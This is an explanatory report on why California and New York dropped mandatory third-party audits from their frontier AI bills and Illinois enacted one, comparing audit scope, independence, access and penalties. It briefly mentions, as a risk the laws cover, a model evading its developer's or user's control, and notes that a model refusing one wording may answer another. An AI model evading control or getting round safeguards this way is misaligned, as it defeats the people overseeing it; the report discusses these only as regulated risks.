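# Mandatory third-party audits in US frontier AI bills: why California and New York dropped them and Illinois enacted one

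## What a mandatory audit is and which bills contained one

Three US states have enacted laws regulating developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models: California and New York in 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the enacted versions do not. The Illinois law includes this requirement, which applies from January 1, 2028. California's legislature passed a separate bill with an audit requirement, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

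The three laws are similar in most other respects. Each requires large developers to publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risk, issue a report with every new model, and notify the state of serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires an audit, which the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), called a significant new obligation "with no analog in California or New York law".

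### Audits, evaluations, inspections and self-review

A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a developer has done what a law, or its own published safety framework, requires. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The auditor gets access to the developer's materials, assesses its internal controls, and signs a report on whether the developer has substantially complied.

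A compliance audit examines a company's conduct, whereas a model evaluation gives the model questions and tasks to measure what it can do or how it behaves. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test each new model before release for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the score passes a stated threshold. An auditor would check whether the company ran the test, whether the score passed the threshold, who saw the result, and whether the company added the safeguards, none of which would require access to the model.

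An audit of the kind Illinois requires would catch a company that skipped half the procedures in its framework, even if the model it released was harmless. It would be much less likely to catch a company that followed its framework but released a dangerous model because its thresholds were wrong, since the act lets each developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capability.

Descriptions of the Illinois law sometimes blur the difference between auditing compliance and certifying safety. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, first describes the duty as "safety audits of frontier AI models", although the body correctly describes a check on compliance with the act's framework requirements. Read literally, the opening phrase means that an auditor certifies that a model is safe, which the statute does not require.

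Only Illinois requires an outside audit, but all three states require large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its report on each new model must summarize how far third-party evaluators were involved. On a plain reading, neither provision requires a developer to use an outside evaluator, and one that used none could say so in its report.

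An audit also differs from a government inspection, in which public officials examine the company. Two bills with audit clauses have passed a final legislative vote, SB 1047 and the Illinois bill, and under both the developer hires the auditor. The state mainly reads the resulting report, and may then go to court over violations.

Self-review is the most common check in these bills. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required several forms of it. Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the procedure. Every year, the developer had to re-examine its own policies and safeguards, and its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance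 for the state attorney general. The bill also had an audit clause, which is a provision that requires a developer to retain an independent auditor. The audit was the only one of these checks that the bill required someone outside the company to perform.

People who work on assurance classify assessors by how independent they are of the developer. The developer is the first party, a contractor working for it is a second party, and an independent assessor is a third party. The developer pays third-party auditors too, which complicates the distinction. The Illinois act addresses this by barring the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and forbidding any payment that depends on the audit's result. The statutes also use "third party" more loosely. In the Illinois definition of "deploy", it means whoever receives the model for use, such as a customer.

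### Which companies, models and documents the laws cover

The California, New York and Illinois laws now share most of their vocabulary. A frontier model is, broadly, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, built for general use and adaptable to many tasks. Under the Illinois and New York laws, the total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or other material modification by the developer.

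A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Illinois requires audits only of these companies. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents.

The earlier bills used spending to determine which developers they covered. SB 1047 covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds by regulation. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing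 power to train such models.

Whether a bill sets its threshold by training cost or by revenue changes which companies need an auditor. A company with $400 million in revenue and a $300 million training run would have needed one under SB 1047 but does not need one under the Illinois law. A company with billions in revenue that trained a frontier model for $80 million would need one only under the Illinois law.

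The safety framework is the published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The current laws call it a "frontier AI framework", while SB 1047 and the New York bill called its predecessor a "safety and security protocol". In the Illinois act, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A framework could therefore comply with the act and still leave out most of the everyday harms people associate with AI, such as biased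 decisions or small-scale fraud.

### The four bills, stage by stage

| Bill | Who was covered | Audit clause at introduction | Audit clause at passage | Audit clause in final law | When audits would start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, and some who fine-tuned them | No (2024) | Yes (Assembly August 28, Senate August 29, 2024) | No law: vetoed in 2024 | January 1, 2026 |
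| California SB 53 | Main duties: frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No (2025) | No (gone from the text of September 5, 2025) | No (in force since January 1, 2026) | 2030, under the deleted clause |
| New York RAISE Act | As passed: developers with more than $100 million in total training costs. As amended: main duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes (March 5, 2025) | No (June 12, 2025) | No (signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027) | No date in the passed text |
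| Illinois SB 315 | Audit duty: frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No (January 24, 2025, when the bill did not concern AI) | Yes (Senate May 21, House May 27, 2026) | Yes (signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027) | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |

Of the four bills, only New York's had an audit clause when it was introduced. Legislators added one to each of the others later. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025) began as a technical correction to the short title of a payday-lending statute. It had nothing to do with AI until May 11, 2026, when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a replacement text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). That text included an audit clause, with audits starting on January 1, 2027. Eight days later Edly-Allen filed a second replacement, also titled *Amendment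 to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which delayed the start by a year.

An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis dated September 11, 2025, lists the ways the bill had been narrowed, beginning with "Omitting the requirement for independent audits starting in 2030" and then the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The version with the audit clause would therefore have covered smaller companies than the Illinois law does, though its audits would have started two years later.

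Published accounts disagree about whether the New York act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed required an audit. According to the law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act of December 2025 required an annual independent audit, and the chapter amendment of March 2026 removed it. (A chapter amendment is a follow-up law, agreed between governor and legislature, that changes a bill already signed.) The bill texts suggest that the requirement was removed earlier. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York*, a tracker's summary labeled A6453A, lists independent third-party audits among the duties. The legislature's next printing, A6453-B of June 9, 2025, has no audit clause.

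That June printing matters because its Senate companion, S6953-B, became law. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* shows that the Assembly substituted S6953-B for A6453-B on June 12, both houses passed it the same day, and Hochul signed it on December 19. The chapter amendment, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, then repealed a single article "as proposed in" both printings, which treats them as one text. Another law firm's summary from July 2025, Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, gives S6953-B the same definition of a large developer as A6453-B.

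Cooley's account of the original act also includes a section protecting whistleblowers and a requirement that a developer have spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model. Neither is in the June text, A6453-B, so Cooley was probably describing an earlier version of the bill. This evidence suggests that New York's audit clause was removed before the legislature voted and that Hochul never signed a bill containing one. The table follows the bill text.

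Sources disagree on when the Illinois bill passed and when it was signed. The House passed it on May 27, but LegiScan, a legislative tracker, dates passage by both houses to May 29 in *IL SB0315*. That was the day Representative Daniel Didech withdrew a motion to reconsider the vote. Latham & Watkins dates the signing to July 7, 2026, but Maggie Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) dates it to July 6, as do Morrison Foerster and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). July 6 has the better evidence because Dougherty, a reporter, photographed the ceremony in Chicago.

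The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to retain an auditor and to have a framework both begin a year later. None of the three laws requires a developer to undergo an independent audit before 2028.

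## What the auditor would have to check

The four audit clauses differ mainly in the standard the auditor applies. Under SB 1047 and the early versions of New York's RAISE Act, the auditor would have checked whether a developer met safety duties set out in the statute, including a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the clause that California lawmakers added to SB 53 in July 2025 and later deleted, the auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its own published protocol. The Illinois clause is closer to SB 53's, but auditors must also examine the company's internal controls, meaning the procedures and lines of responsibility that make its staff follow the rules.

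### SB 1047 and the early RAISE Act

The final text of the California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) called for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this section". That section, 22603, contained most of the bill's duties for developers. Some were easy to check. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of its protocol, keep records of its tests, report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and be able to shut its model down promptly. An auditor could confirm most of these from documents.

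Other duties in the section called for judgment. The developer's cybersecurity had to be appropriate to the risks, including attacks by sophisticated and well-funded adversaries. Its protocol had to specify protections that, if they worked, would amount to reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

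Reasonable care is a familiar legal standard, roughly what a careful person would do in the same position, but there is little settled practice on what it means for a frontier model. SB 1047 listed four considerations:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
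- the rigor of the developer's work in investigating and managing the risk.

The list separates the quality of a protocol from a company's compliance with it. It appears in the bill's enforcement provisions, which suggests that legislators wrote it mainly for courts, but an auditor would have had good reason to use it too.

The bill also directed the state's Government Operations Agency to issue binding rules for audits and more specific guidance on developers' duties by January 1, 2027. The audit duty was to begin a year earlier, so the first audits could have gone ahead with no state guidance on what reasonable care required.

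The New York clause closely followed SB 1047's. New York State Senate's *S. 6953* (2025), the Senate version introduced in March 2025, called for a yearly audit of compliance with all of its section 1421. As in SB 1047, the auditor had to assess the developer's steps to comply, identify any noncompliance, assess internal controls, and sign the result. Section 1421 required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. It did not use the phrase "reasonable care". The auditor would have had to decide which safeguards were appropriate and which risks were unreasonable, without SB 1047's list of considerations or any promise of state rules.

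The New York State Senate kept this clause's audit scope in the bill's first revision, S6953-A, which PolicyRisk dates to June 3, 2025. The June 9 revision, S6953-B, dropped the clause, so the RAISE Act as passed has no audit scope to compare.

The same revision removed a second provision that an auditor would have relied on. Earlier versions required a protocol to be detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The Assembly's matching text, A6453-B, instead requires the protocol to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the article (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Under that wording, developers no longer have to make promises that an outsider can check. New York legislators kept the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, which were the hardest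 standards to judge, but removed the outside auditor who would have judged them.

Other accounts besides Cooley's also appear to rely on the older text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 16, 2025 analysis of SB 53 called third-party audits arguably the most significant difference between that bill and the RAISE Act. Its footnote links to the earlier A version of the New York bill. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the signed act, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, also lists an annual audit, although its comparison table cites the B versions, which have none.

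### SB 53 and the Illinois act

SB 53's author accepted a much narrower audit clause in July 2025. Under the amendments printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, the auditor had to report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol, along with any substantial noncompliance in the previous year. The report also had to identify any part of the protocol "not … stated clearly enough to determine whether the large developer has complied".

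The audit did not cover most of the bill's other duties, including its model reports, incident reports and ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor had to check such matters only where the developer's protocol also dealt with them. The clause did not require the auditor to assess internal controls.

The word "substantially" narrowed the audit further. An auditor under SB 53 could have left out minor instances of noncompliance, although SB 1047 would have required a report of every instance the auditor identified. SB 53 did not define "substantially."

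The committee seems to have expected more of auditors than the clause required. It argued in its analysis that the public would benefit from auditors who could verify compliance with protocols and also evaluate "whether appropriate methodologies are being used to mitigate catastrophic risks". The clause required auditors only to verify compliance. Since the bill set no particular standards for protocols, it gave auditors none for judging a developer's methods.

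Accounts of the Illinois audit clause differ on its scope. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says the audit covers compliance with the act's section on frontier AI frameworks. Latham & Watkins says it covers compliance with the whole act, and the Illinois Senate Democrats, the caucus of the bill's sponsor, also refer to audits "assessing compliance with the law". DLA Piper's reading is probably correct, because its alert quotes the audit provision and ties it to a specific section, and Morrison Foerster also describes a check on the framework requirements.

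The audit's scope would matter if, for example, a developer took two weeks to report a serious incident that the act required it to report within 72 hours. If the audit covers the whole act, the auditor has to consider the delay. If it covers only the framework section, the auditor has to consider the delay only if the developer also departed from its framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to such incidents.

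Even on the narrower reading, an Illinois auditor has more to examine than an SB 53 auditor would have had. According to Latham & Watkins, the framework must describe how the developer:

- incorporates national, international and industry best practices;
- defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk;
- applies and reviews mitigations before deployment;
- uses third parties to assess risk;
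- protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- governs all this internally.

An auditor can check whether the framework covers every required subject and whether the company followed it. The report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend ways to improve compliance.

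The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for implementation have real authority. DLA Piper notes that the act does not otherwise define internal controls. Latham & Watkins suggests that they could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic risk, written procedures for escalating incidents, and controls on changes to the framework. These could show whether an employee who doubted a test had anyone to tell, but not that the company's tests are good enough.

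### One developer under four clauses

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkspur, is large enough for all four measures to apply. In its framework, Larkspur promises to test for weapons risk before each release, and it releases three models in a year.

In case A, the framework describes a demanding test in detail, but Larkspur skips it before the third release to meet a deadline. In case B, Larkspur promises only "appropriate testing for weapons risks where warranted" in its framework, and runs some informal checks. In case C, Larkspur promises in its framework that staff will ask each model ten questions about biological weapons and treat it as safe if it refuses to answer. Larkspur does exactly this before all three releases, but the test is too weak, because a model that refuses a question in one wording may answer it in another.

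The table shows what each auditor would have to report. The RAISE Act column uses the June 3, 2025 text, the last version known to contain an audit clause.

| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 3 text | SB 53, July 2025 clause | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Larkspur skips the test | Noncompliance | Noncompliance | Substantial noncompliance, if the auditor considers the lapse substantial | A material deviation, with an explanation |
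| B: the promise is too vague to check | Noncompliance | Noncompliance | A part of the protocol too unclear to judge | No express duty to report vagueness; possibly a deficient framework |
| C: Larkspur keeps a promise that is too weak | Noncompliance, if the auditor finds a lack of reasonable care | Noncompliance, if the auditor finds the safeguards inappropriate or the risk unreasonable | Nothing | Probably nothing about the test's weakness |

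Case A is the easiest for all four auditors. SB 1047 required the developer to ensure that staff implemented the protocol "as written", so the missing test would have been a clear violation. Larkspur might also have broken the separate duty to assess each model's capacity for critical harm before release, if it had no other evidence about weapons risk. The New York text required the developer to "implement" its protocol, and an auditor would almost certainly have read that to include running the tests. Under SB 53, Larkspur could have argued that it was still in substantial compliance after missing one test out of three, though this would be hard to defend when the test concerned weapons and the model had been released. The Illinois auditor must record the deviation and explain it, so the report should show that the company put its deadline first.

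In case B, the vagueness itself would have violated SB 1047, which required a protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check them. The June 3 New York text included a similar requirement in its definition of a protocol. Under SB 53, the auditor would have listed the promise as unclear without having to decide whether the vagueness broke the law. The vagueness might well have broken it, because the bill separately required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail".

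The Illinois outcome in case B is less certain. Neither DLA Piper nor Latham & Watkins lists unclear promises among the things an Illinois auditor must report. An auditor could conclude that Larkspur's phrase does not really describe how it assesses risk, so the framework is deficient. A more lenient auditor could decide that the informal checks were "appropriate testing" and report substantial compliance.

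The clauses differ most in Case C. Under SB 1047, the testing procedure itself had to reflect reasonable care in evaluating whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. An auditor could have found Larkspur's ten questions inadequate, perhaps by comparing them with rival developers' tests, without showing that any of the three models was dangerous. The New York auditor could have reached a similar conclusion, because a protocol had to specify reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk.

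The auditor would have found it much harder to decide whether Larkspur had also broken either bill's ban on risky releases. That depended on what the models could do, and Larkspur's test provides almost no information about that. The auditor might have needed a new model evaluation, but both bills gave auditors access to "unredacted materials" without mentioning access to the model.

Under SB 53, Larkspur would have received a clean report in case C because it made a clear promise and kept it. The Illinois auditor would probably also find substantial compliance, provided the framework covered the other required subjects. The auditor must make recommendations, but according to DLA Piper these concern the company's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". Larkspur already complies with its ten-question test.

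### Judging adequacy or checking adherence

These results come from which of two kinds of audit each bill chose. An adherence audit checks whether a developer did what it promised, while an adequacy audit also judges whether the promise was good enough. SB 1047 and the early version of the RAISE Act required both. SB 53's clause required only an adherence audit, and the Illinois act mostly does the same.

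Larkspur's test is easy to judge because the example makes it obviously weak, but real tests would be harder to judge. A developer might give a model 200 questions written by biologists, remove its tendency to refuse, and compare its answers with what a novice could find using a search engine. Specialists could still disagree about whether 200 questions were enough, what score should count as dangerous, and how hard the testers should have tried to get around the safeguards.

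The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its July 2025 analysis that the extent of the risk from rogue or deceptive AI was a matter of "considerable disagreement among experts". It also quoted a summary of public comments on a state working group's draft report, which mentioned "the lack of evaluation standards and broader measurement science". Without agreed standards, two competent auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions about whether it had taken reasonable care.

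An adequacy finding would also have had serious legal consequences, because under SB 1047 an auditor who reported that a released model posed an unreasonable risk would in effect have been reporting an illegal release. A private firm would have had to make that judgment about its own client, on a question that experts dispute. Many auditors would probably have described the company's process at length and said little about whether the risk was acceptable. Under an annual schedule, a model could also be in public use for months before the auditor examined its release.

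Adherence is more manageable, because two auditors with the same records of tests, results and approvals should usually agree.

A developer can improve the results of an adherence audit by promising less. A company that commits to ten demanding tests and completes nine has a failure to report, while one that commits to a single easy test and completes it has none, although its models may be much less safe. Adherence audits could therefore encourage developers to weaken their frameworks, particularly if customers and journalists take a clean audit as a sign that the models are safe.

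Publication is the main protection against weak promises. Frameworks are public apart from redactions, so outside experts can criticize a weak promise even if the auditor cannot. The committee similarly argued that developers should have to disclose their risk thresholds so that outside experts could test models against them and check the developers' reports. On this view, the auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, and other people judge whether the promises were good enough.

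That arrangement works only if the promises are clear. SB 53's second question mattered because a developer whose vague language was flagged in an audit report would have had to clarify it or receive the same finding the next year. The Illinois act has no express question of this kind, so it leaves more to the individual auditor's judgment. This may be a greater weakness than its silence on adequacy, since outsiders can criticize a weak promise but can do little about one that has no definite meaning.

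An audit can also examine adequacy to some extent without asking the auditor to decide how much risk is reasonable. SB 1047 would have required a developer's annual statement of compliance to assess the risk that following the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm. That duty fell within the audited section, so the auditor could have checked whether the developer had made the assessment, even without forming its own view of the risk. The Illinois requirement to describe how a framework incorporates best practices could work similarly. If Larkspur's framework committed it to a recognized industry standard for weapons testing, an auditor could compare the ten questions with that standard. This comparison would become more useful as standards improve, but only for developers that adopt them.

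A more recent New York proposal would extend the adherence audit to a company's public statements. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require large frontier developers to hire a third-party verifier every year. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had also introduced the Senate version of the RAISE Act with its much broader audit, introduced the bill on May 15, 2026. The verifier would report whether the developer had complied with its framework, where the framework needed more clarity and detail, whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the verifier's findings. In case C, Larkspur could still pass the compliance check with its ten questions. But if it had told the public that it put every model through months of expert testing, the verifier would have to report the discrepancy.

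## Who may audit, what they may see and who reads the report

Under all four audit clauses, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. No state official assigns the auditor or has to approve the choice. The clauses differ in how far they limit the developer's influence over the audit and in how much of the report the developer must share outside the company.

### Independence and expertise

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed called for a "third-party auditor" to perform an "independent audit", but defined neither phrase. The original RAISE Act, which went before both houses of the New York legislature in March 2025, used nearly the same words, also without definitions. So did the clause added to SB 53 in July 2025. All three bills would have prevented a developer from giving the job to its own compliance staff, but none expressly barred it from hiring a firm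 that owned its shares, sold it consulting services or would earn a bonus for a clean report.

A court might have ruled that such a firm was not independent, but probably only after the audit was over. SB 1047 at least required California's Government Operations Agency to write audit rules, including some to ensure auditors' independence. The New York bill and SB 53 gave nobody that task.

The Illinois act itself contains the independence rules, which ban mutual financial interests and results-based fees, but it does not define "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, but it is less clear whether consulting work does. Suppose a firm earns $5 million a year advising a developer on security and $500,000 for auditing it. The firm has a strong reason to keep the developer happy, but it could argue that fees for services are not an interest in the company.

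The act also does not limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor, or require a developer that changes auditors to explain why. A developer could respond to a harsh report by hiring a different auditor the next year. Auditors face this pressure to soften their findings whenever the companies they check also pay them, and a ban on results-based fees does not remove it.

The Illinois act relies partly on disclosure instead. The audit report must list the people who worked on the audit, describe the firm's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and disclose any conflicts those people have. Read literally, the last requirement covers an auditor whose spouse works for the developer, but it may not cover a $5 million consulting contract between the firm and the developer.

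SB 1047 and the New York bill did not require auditors to have any particular expertise. The amendments to SB 53 printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required the auditor to employ or contract at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models. This combination suits an audit of whether a company followed its own protocol, because a compliance specialist can trace a decision through the company's records and a technical specialist can tell whether a document described as a weapons-risk test records one.

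Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It does not mention compliance expertise. The experience can also be in the past, whereas SB 53 required the experts to be available for the audit itself. Under the Illinois law, a firm could cite a safety researcher it had employed two years earlier, even if the researcher had since left, but it would still have to show that it was competent to do the audit. A new firm founded by safety researchers could have qualified easily under SB 53 if it also hired a compliance specialist, but might have trouble showing the past experience that Illinois requires.

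### Access to the company's materials

SB 1047 and the New York bill entitled the auditor to unredacted materials "as necessary" for the audit. SB 53 more specifically required the developer to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the bill, along with any other materials reasonably necessary for the assessment. The Illinois rule is similar and expressly includes unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act.

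None of the clauses expressly gives the auditor a right to interview employees. This is a particular problem for the three that require an assessment of internal controls (all except SB 53's), because the auditor must consider whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have been given real power. An organization chart shows who holds the title, but an auditor would usually have to ask people whether that person has ever delayed a release and what happened afterward.

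The clauses also provide no way to settle a dispute over which materials are necessary. An auditor who could not get a document might refuse to sign the report. In Illinois the auditor must describe the nature of the information it reviewed, so a careful auditor could record there what the developer withheld.

Only the Illinois act expressly lets the developer control how the auditor handles confidential material. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These limits make sense because a developer's records may describe weaknesses in its defenses or ways to get dangerous information from a model, and an audit firm's computers could be easier to break into than the developer's.

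An auditor who cannot keep notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later, and the state could have little to examine if it suspected a careless audit. The act exempts any work papers the state receives from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected that it might receive some, but the act does not require auditors to keep any.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem when an auditor discovers something too urgent to leave for the annual report. The July text of SB 53 barred developers from using contracts to stop outside companies that help assess catastrophic risk from reporting such a risk, or a violation of the bill, to the attorney general or a federal authority. This protection would probably have covered auditors. SB 1047 and the New York bill extended their whistleblower protections to contractors involved in assessing risk. However, New York's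 definition covered work done "on behalf of the large developer", and an independent auditor arguably does not work on the developer's behalf.

The Illinois act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That protection does not mention contractors or auditors, and the act expressly allows the developer to impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. Unless another law protects the auditor, one that finds evidence of a concealed incident may have to break its contract or stay silent until the report comes out.

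### What the report contains and who receives it

Illinois requires the most information about how the auditor worked, because the report must explain the methodology as well as give the findings. Readers can then tell whether a finding of "substantially complied" is based on a month of checking test records or a few days of reading policies.

The Illinois audit report covers compliance with section 10 of the act. That section includes the framework duties, the reports on new models and the ban on misleading statements, but not incident reporting.

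The table shows where each report goes.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, March 2025 text | SB 53, July 2025 clause | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Redacted report | Redacted report | Anonymized, combined information in the attorney general's annual report | Redacted report and a high-level summary |
| What the state gets automatically | Redacted report | Redacted report | High-level summary | Redacted report |
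| What the state can get on request | Unredacted report | Unredacted report | No right stated | Report with permitted redactions |
| Deadline | None stated | None stated | 30 days after the auditor completes the audit | 30 days after the developer receives the report |
| How long the developer keeps the full report | While the model is available, plus five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years | While a model is deployed, plus five years |

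The public would have learned the least under SB 53. According to the committee's analysis, the attorney general's annual public report would include the summary of each audit, but the amendments called for "anonymized and aggregated information". Only a few companies train models this large, so the report might have disclosed that five developers had been audited and that one, unnamed, had substantially failed to follow its protocol. That would have been little help to a customer choosing between companies' models. The bill would also have exempted the summaries from California's public-records law, although the attorney general could have shared them with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government.

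SB 53's audit clause was better than the other three in one respect, because the auditor wrote the summary and sent it directly to the attorney general. The summary had to "fairly present, in all material respects, the outcome of the audit", and the auditor could not knowingly omit a material fact. Under the other three, the developer sends the report to the state and decides what to redact. In Illinois the developer also publishes the high-level summary, and the auditor does not have to write or approve it. The act's ban on misleading statements gives some protection against a flattering summary, but it exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

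All three bills that require a published report allow redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, among other reasons. They differ mainly in who can check the redactions. Under SB 1047 and the New York bill, the attorney general could have asked for the full report and compared it with the published one. SB 1047 exempted reports obtained this way from public-records requests. The New York bill had no such exemption of its own, so the state's general public-records law would have determined whether outsiders could get them.

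The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request the report only "with redactions". Suppose an auditor writes that a contractor's delay led Larkspur, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, to skip testing whether its model would help someone make a particular nerve agent. Larkspur might reasonably redact the agent's name. If it also redacted the reason for skipping the test, officials would see only a blacked-out passage and Larkspur's justification for the redaction, which the act requires the company to publish as far as security allows. They would probably have to open an investigation or go to court to see the rest.

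The act is not entirely consistent on this point. Its public-records exemptions cover "any unredacted version" of an audit report held by the state, but the audit clause doesn't require developers to hand one over. It is also unclear why officials would need to request a redacted report that the developer must already have sent them. Perhaps the copy provided on request would have fewer redactions than the published one, because the act lists the permitted grounds for redacting it, while the published copy need only have "appropriate redactions". Those grounds include trade secrets, however, so the state could still receive an incomplete report.

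### Penalties for auditors and developers

California's two bills would have penalized auditors as well as developers. The Illinois act penalizes only developers, and the New York bill seems to have done the same.

| | Maximum penalty for the auditor | Maximum penalty for a developer that has no audit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, $10 million in total for related violations | None, unless the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
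| RAISE Act, March 2025 text | None specified | 5 percent of the computing cost of training its frontier models, then 15 percent |
| SB 53, July 2025 clause | $10,000 | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on knowledge, risk and repetition |
| Illinois act | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53's penalty for auditors was much smaller than SB 1047's, but easier to incur. It applied to any violation, even an accidental one, while SB 1047 required intent or reckless disregard for most violations by auditors. Under SB 53, an auditor that sent its summary a day late could have owed up to $10,000. But a developer that published a document late for the first time would have had 30 days after notice from the attorney general to correct the problem and pay nothing, as long as it hadn't known it was breaking the law and hadn't created a serious risk.

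A $10,000 penalty would do little to deter a firm from writing a false report for a valuable client. The $10 million ceiling in SB 1047 could have deterred one, but it applied only to a series of related violations. SB 1047 also let the attorney general seek damages for violations, including punitive damages, and did not limit those remedies to cases against developers.

The New York bill required auditors to follow best practices but set no penalty aimed at them. Its fines depended on what the developer had spent on training, so they were clearly meant for developers. Because the bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models, the maximum fine for a first missed audit would have been more than $5 million, well above the Illinois figure.

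The Illinois act sets no penalty for an auditor that knowingly signs a false report, and its ban on misleading statements applies only to developers. Other laws still apply, so the auditor could be sued for fraud or breach of contract. But usually only the developer, as the client, could sue for breach of contract, and it would have little reason to do so over a report that was falsely favorable.

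### Errors in SB 1047's audit provisions

SB 1047's rules for auditors contained three drafting errors. One was a wrong cross-reference in section 22603(e)(2), which required auditors to follow regulations issued under section 11547.6(d). That subdivision dealt with how much computing power would bring a model under the law, and the audit rules were in subdivision (e). The mistake would probably have caused little trouble, because subdivision (e) expressly made its rules binding on these audits.

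The penalties contained another error. The bill singled out auditors who violated "paragraph (6)" of the audit clause, but that paragraph applied to developers, who had to publish the report and give it to the attorney general. The ban on material misrepresentations by auditors was in paragraph (7). Dishonest auditors would still have been liable, because the bill separately penalized intentional or reckless violations of the rest of the clause, and a knowing misrepresentation would almost always meet that test.

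Both references point to the provision just before the correct one. The most likely explanation is that legislators inserted new text during the bill's many revisions and did not update the references, but this is an inference from the numbering.

The third error could have mattered more. The sentence on auditor penalties capped them at $50,000 "for a first violation of Section 22604". That section regulated companies that rent out large computing clusters and had nothing to do with audits. Read literally, the bill set no amount for an auditor's first violation, and an audit firm could have argued that it owed nothing. A court would probably have rejected the argument, because the same sentence named auditors among those who must pay and the bill called for a liberal reading. If Newsom had signed the bill, legislators could also have corrected all three errors before audits began in 2026.

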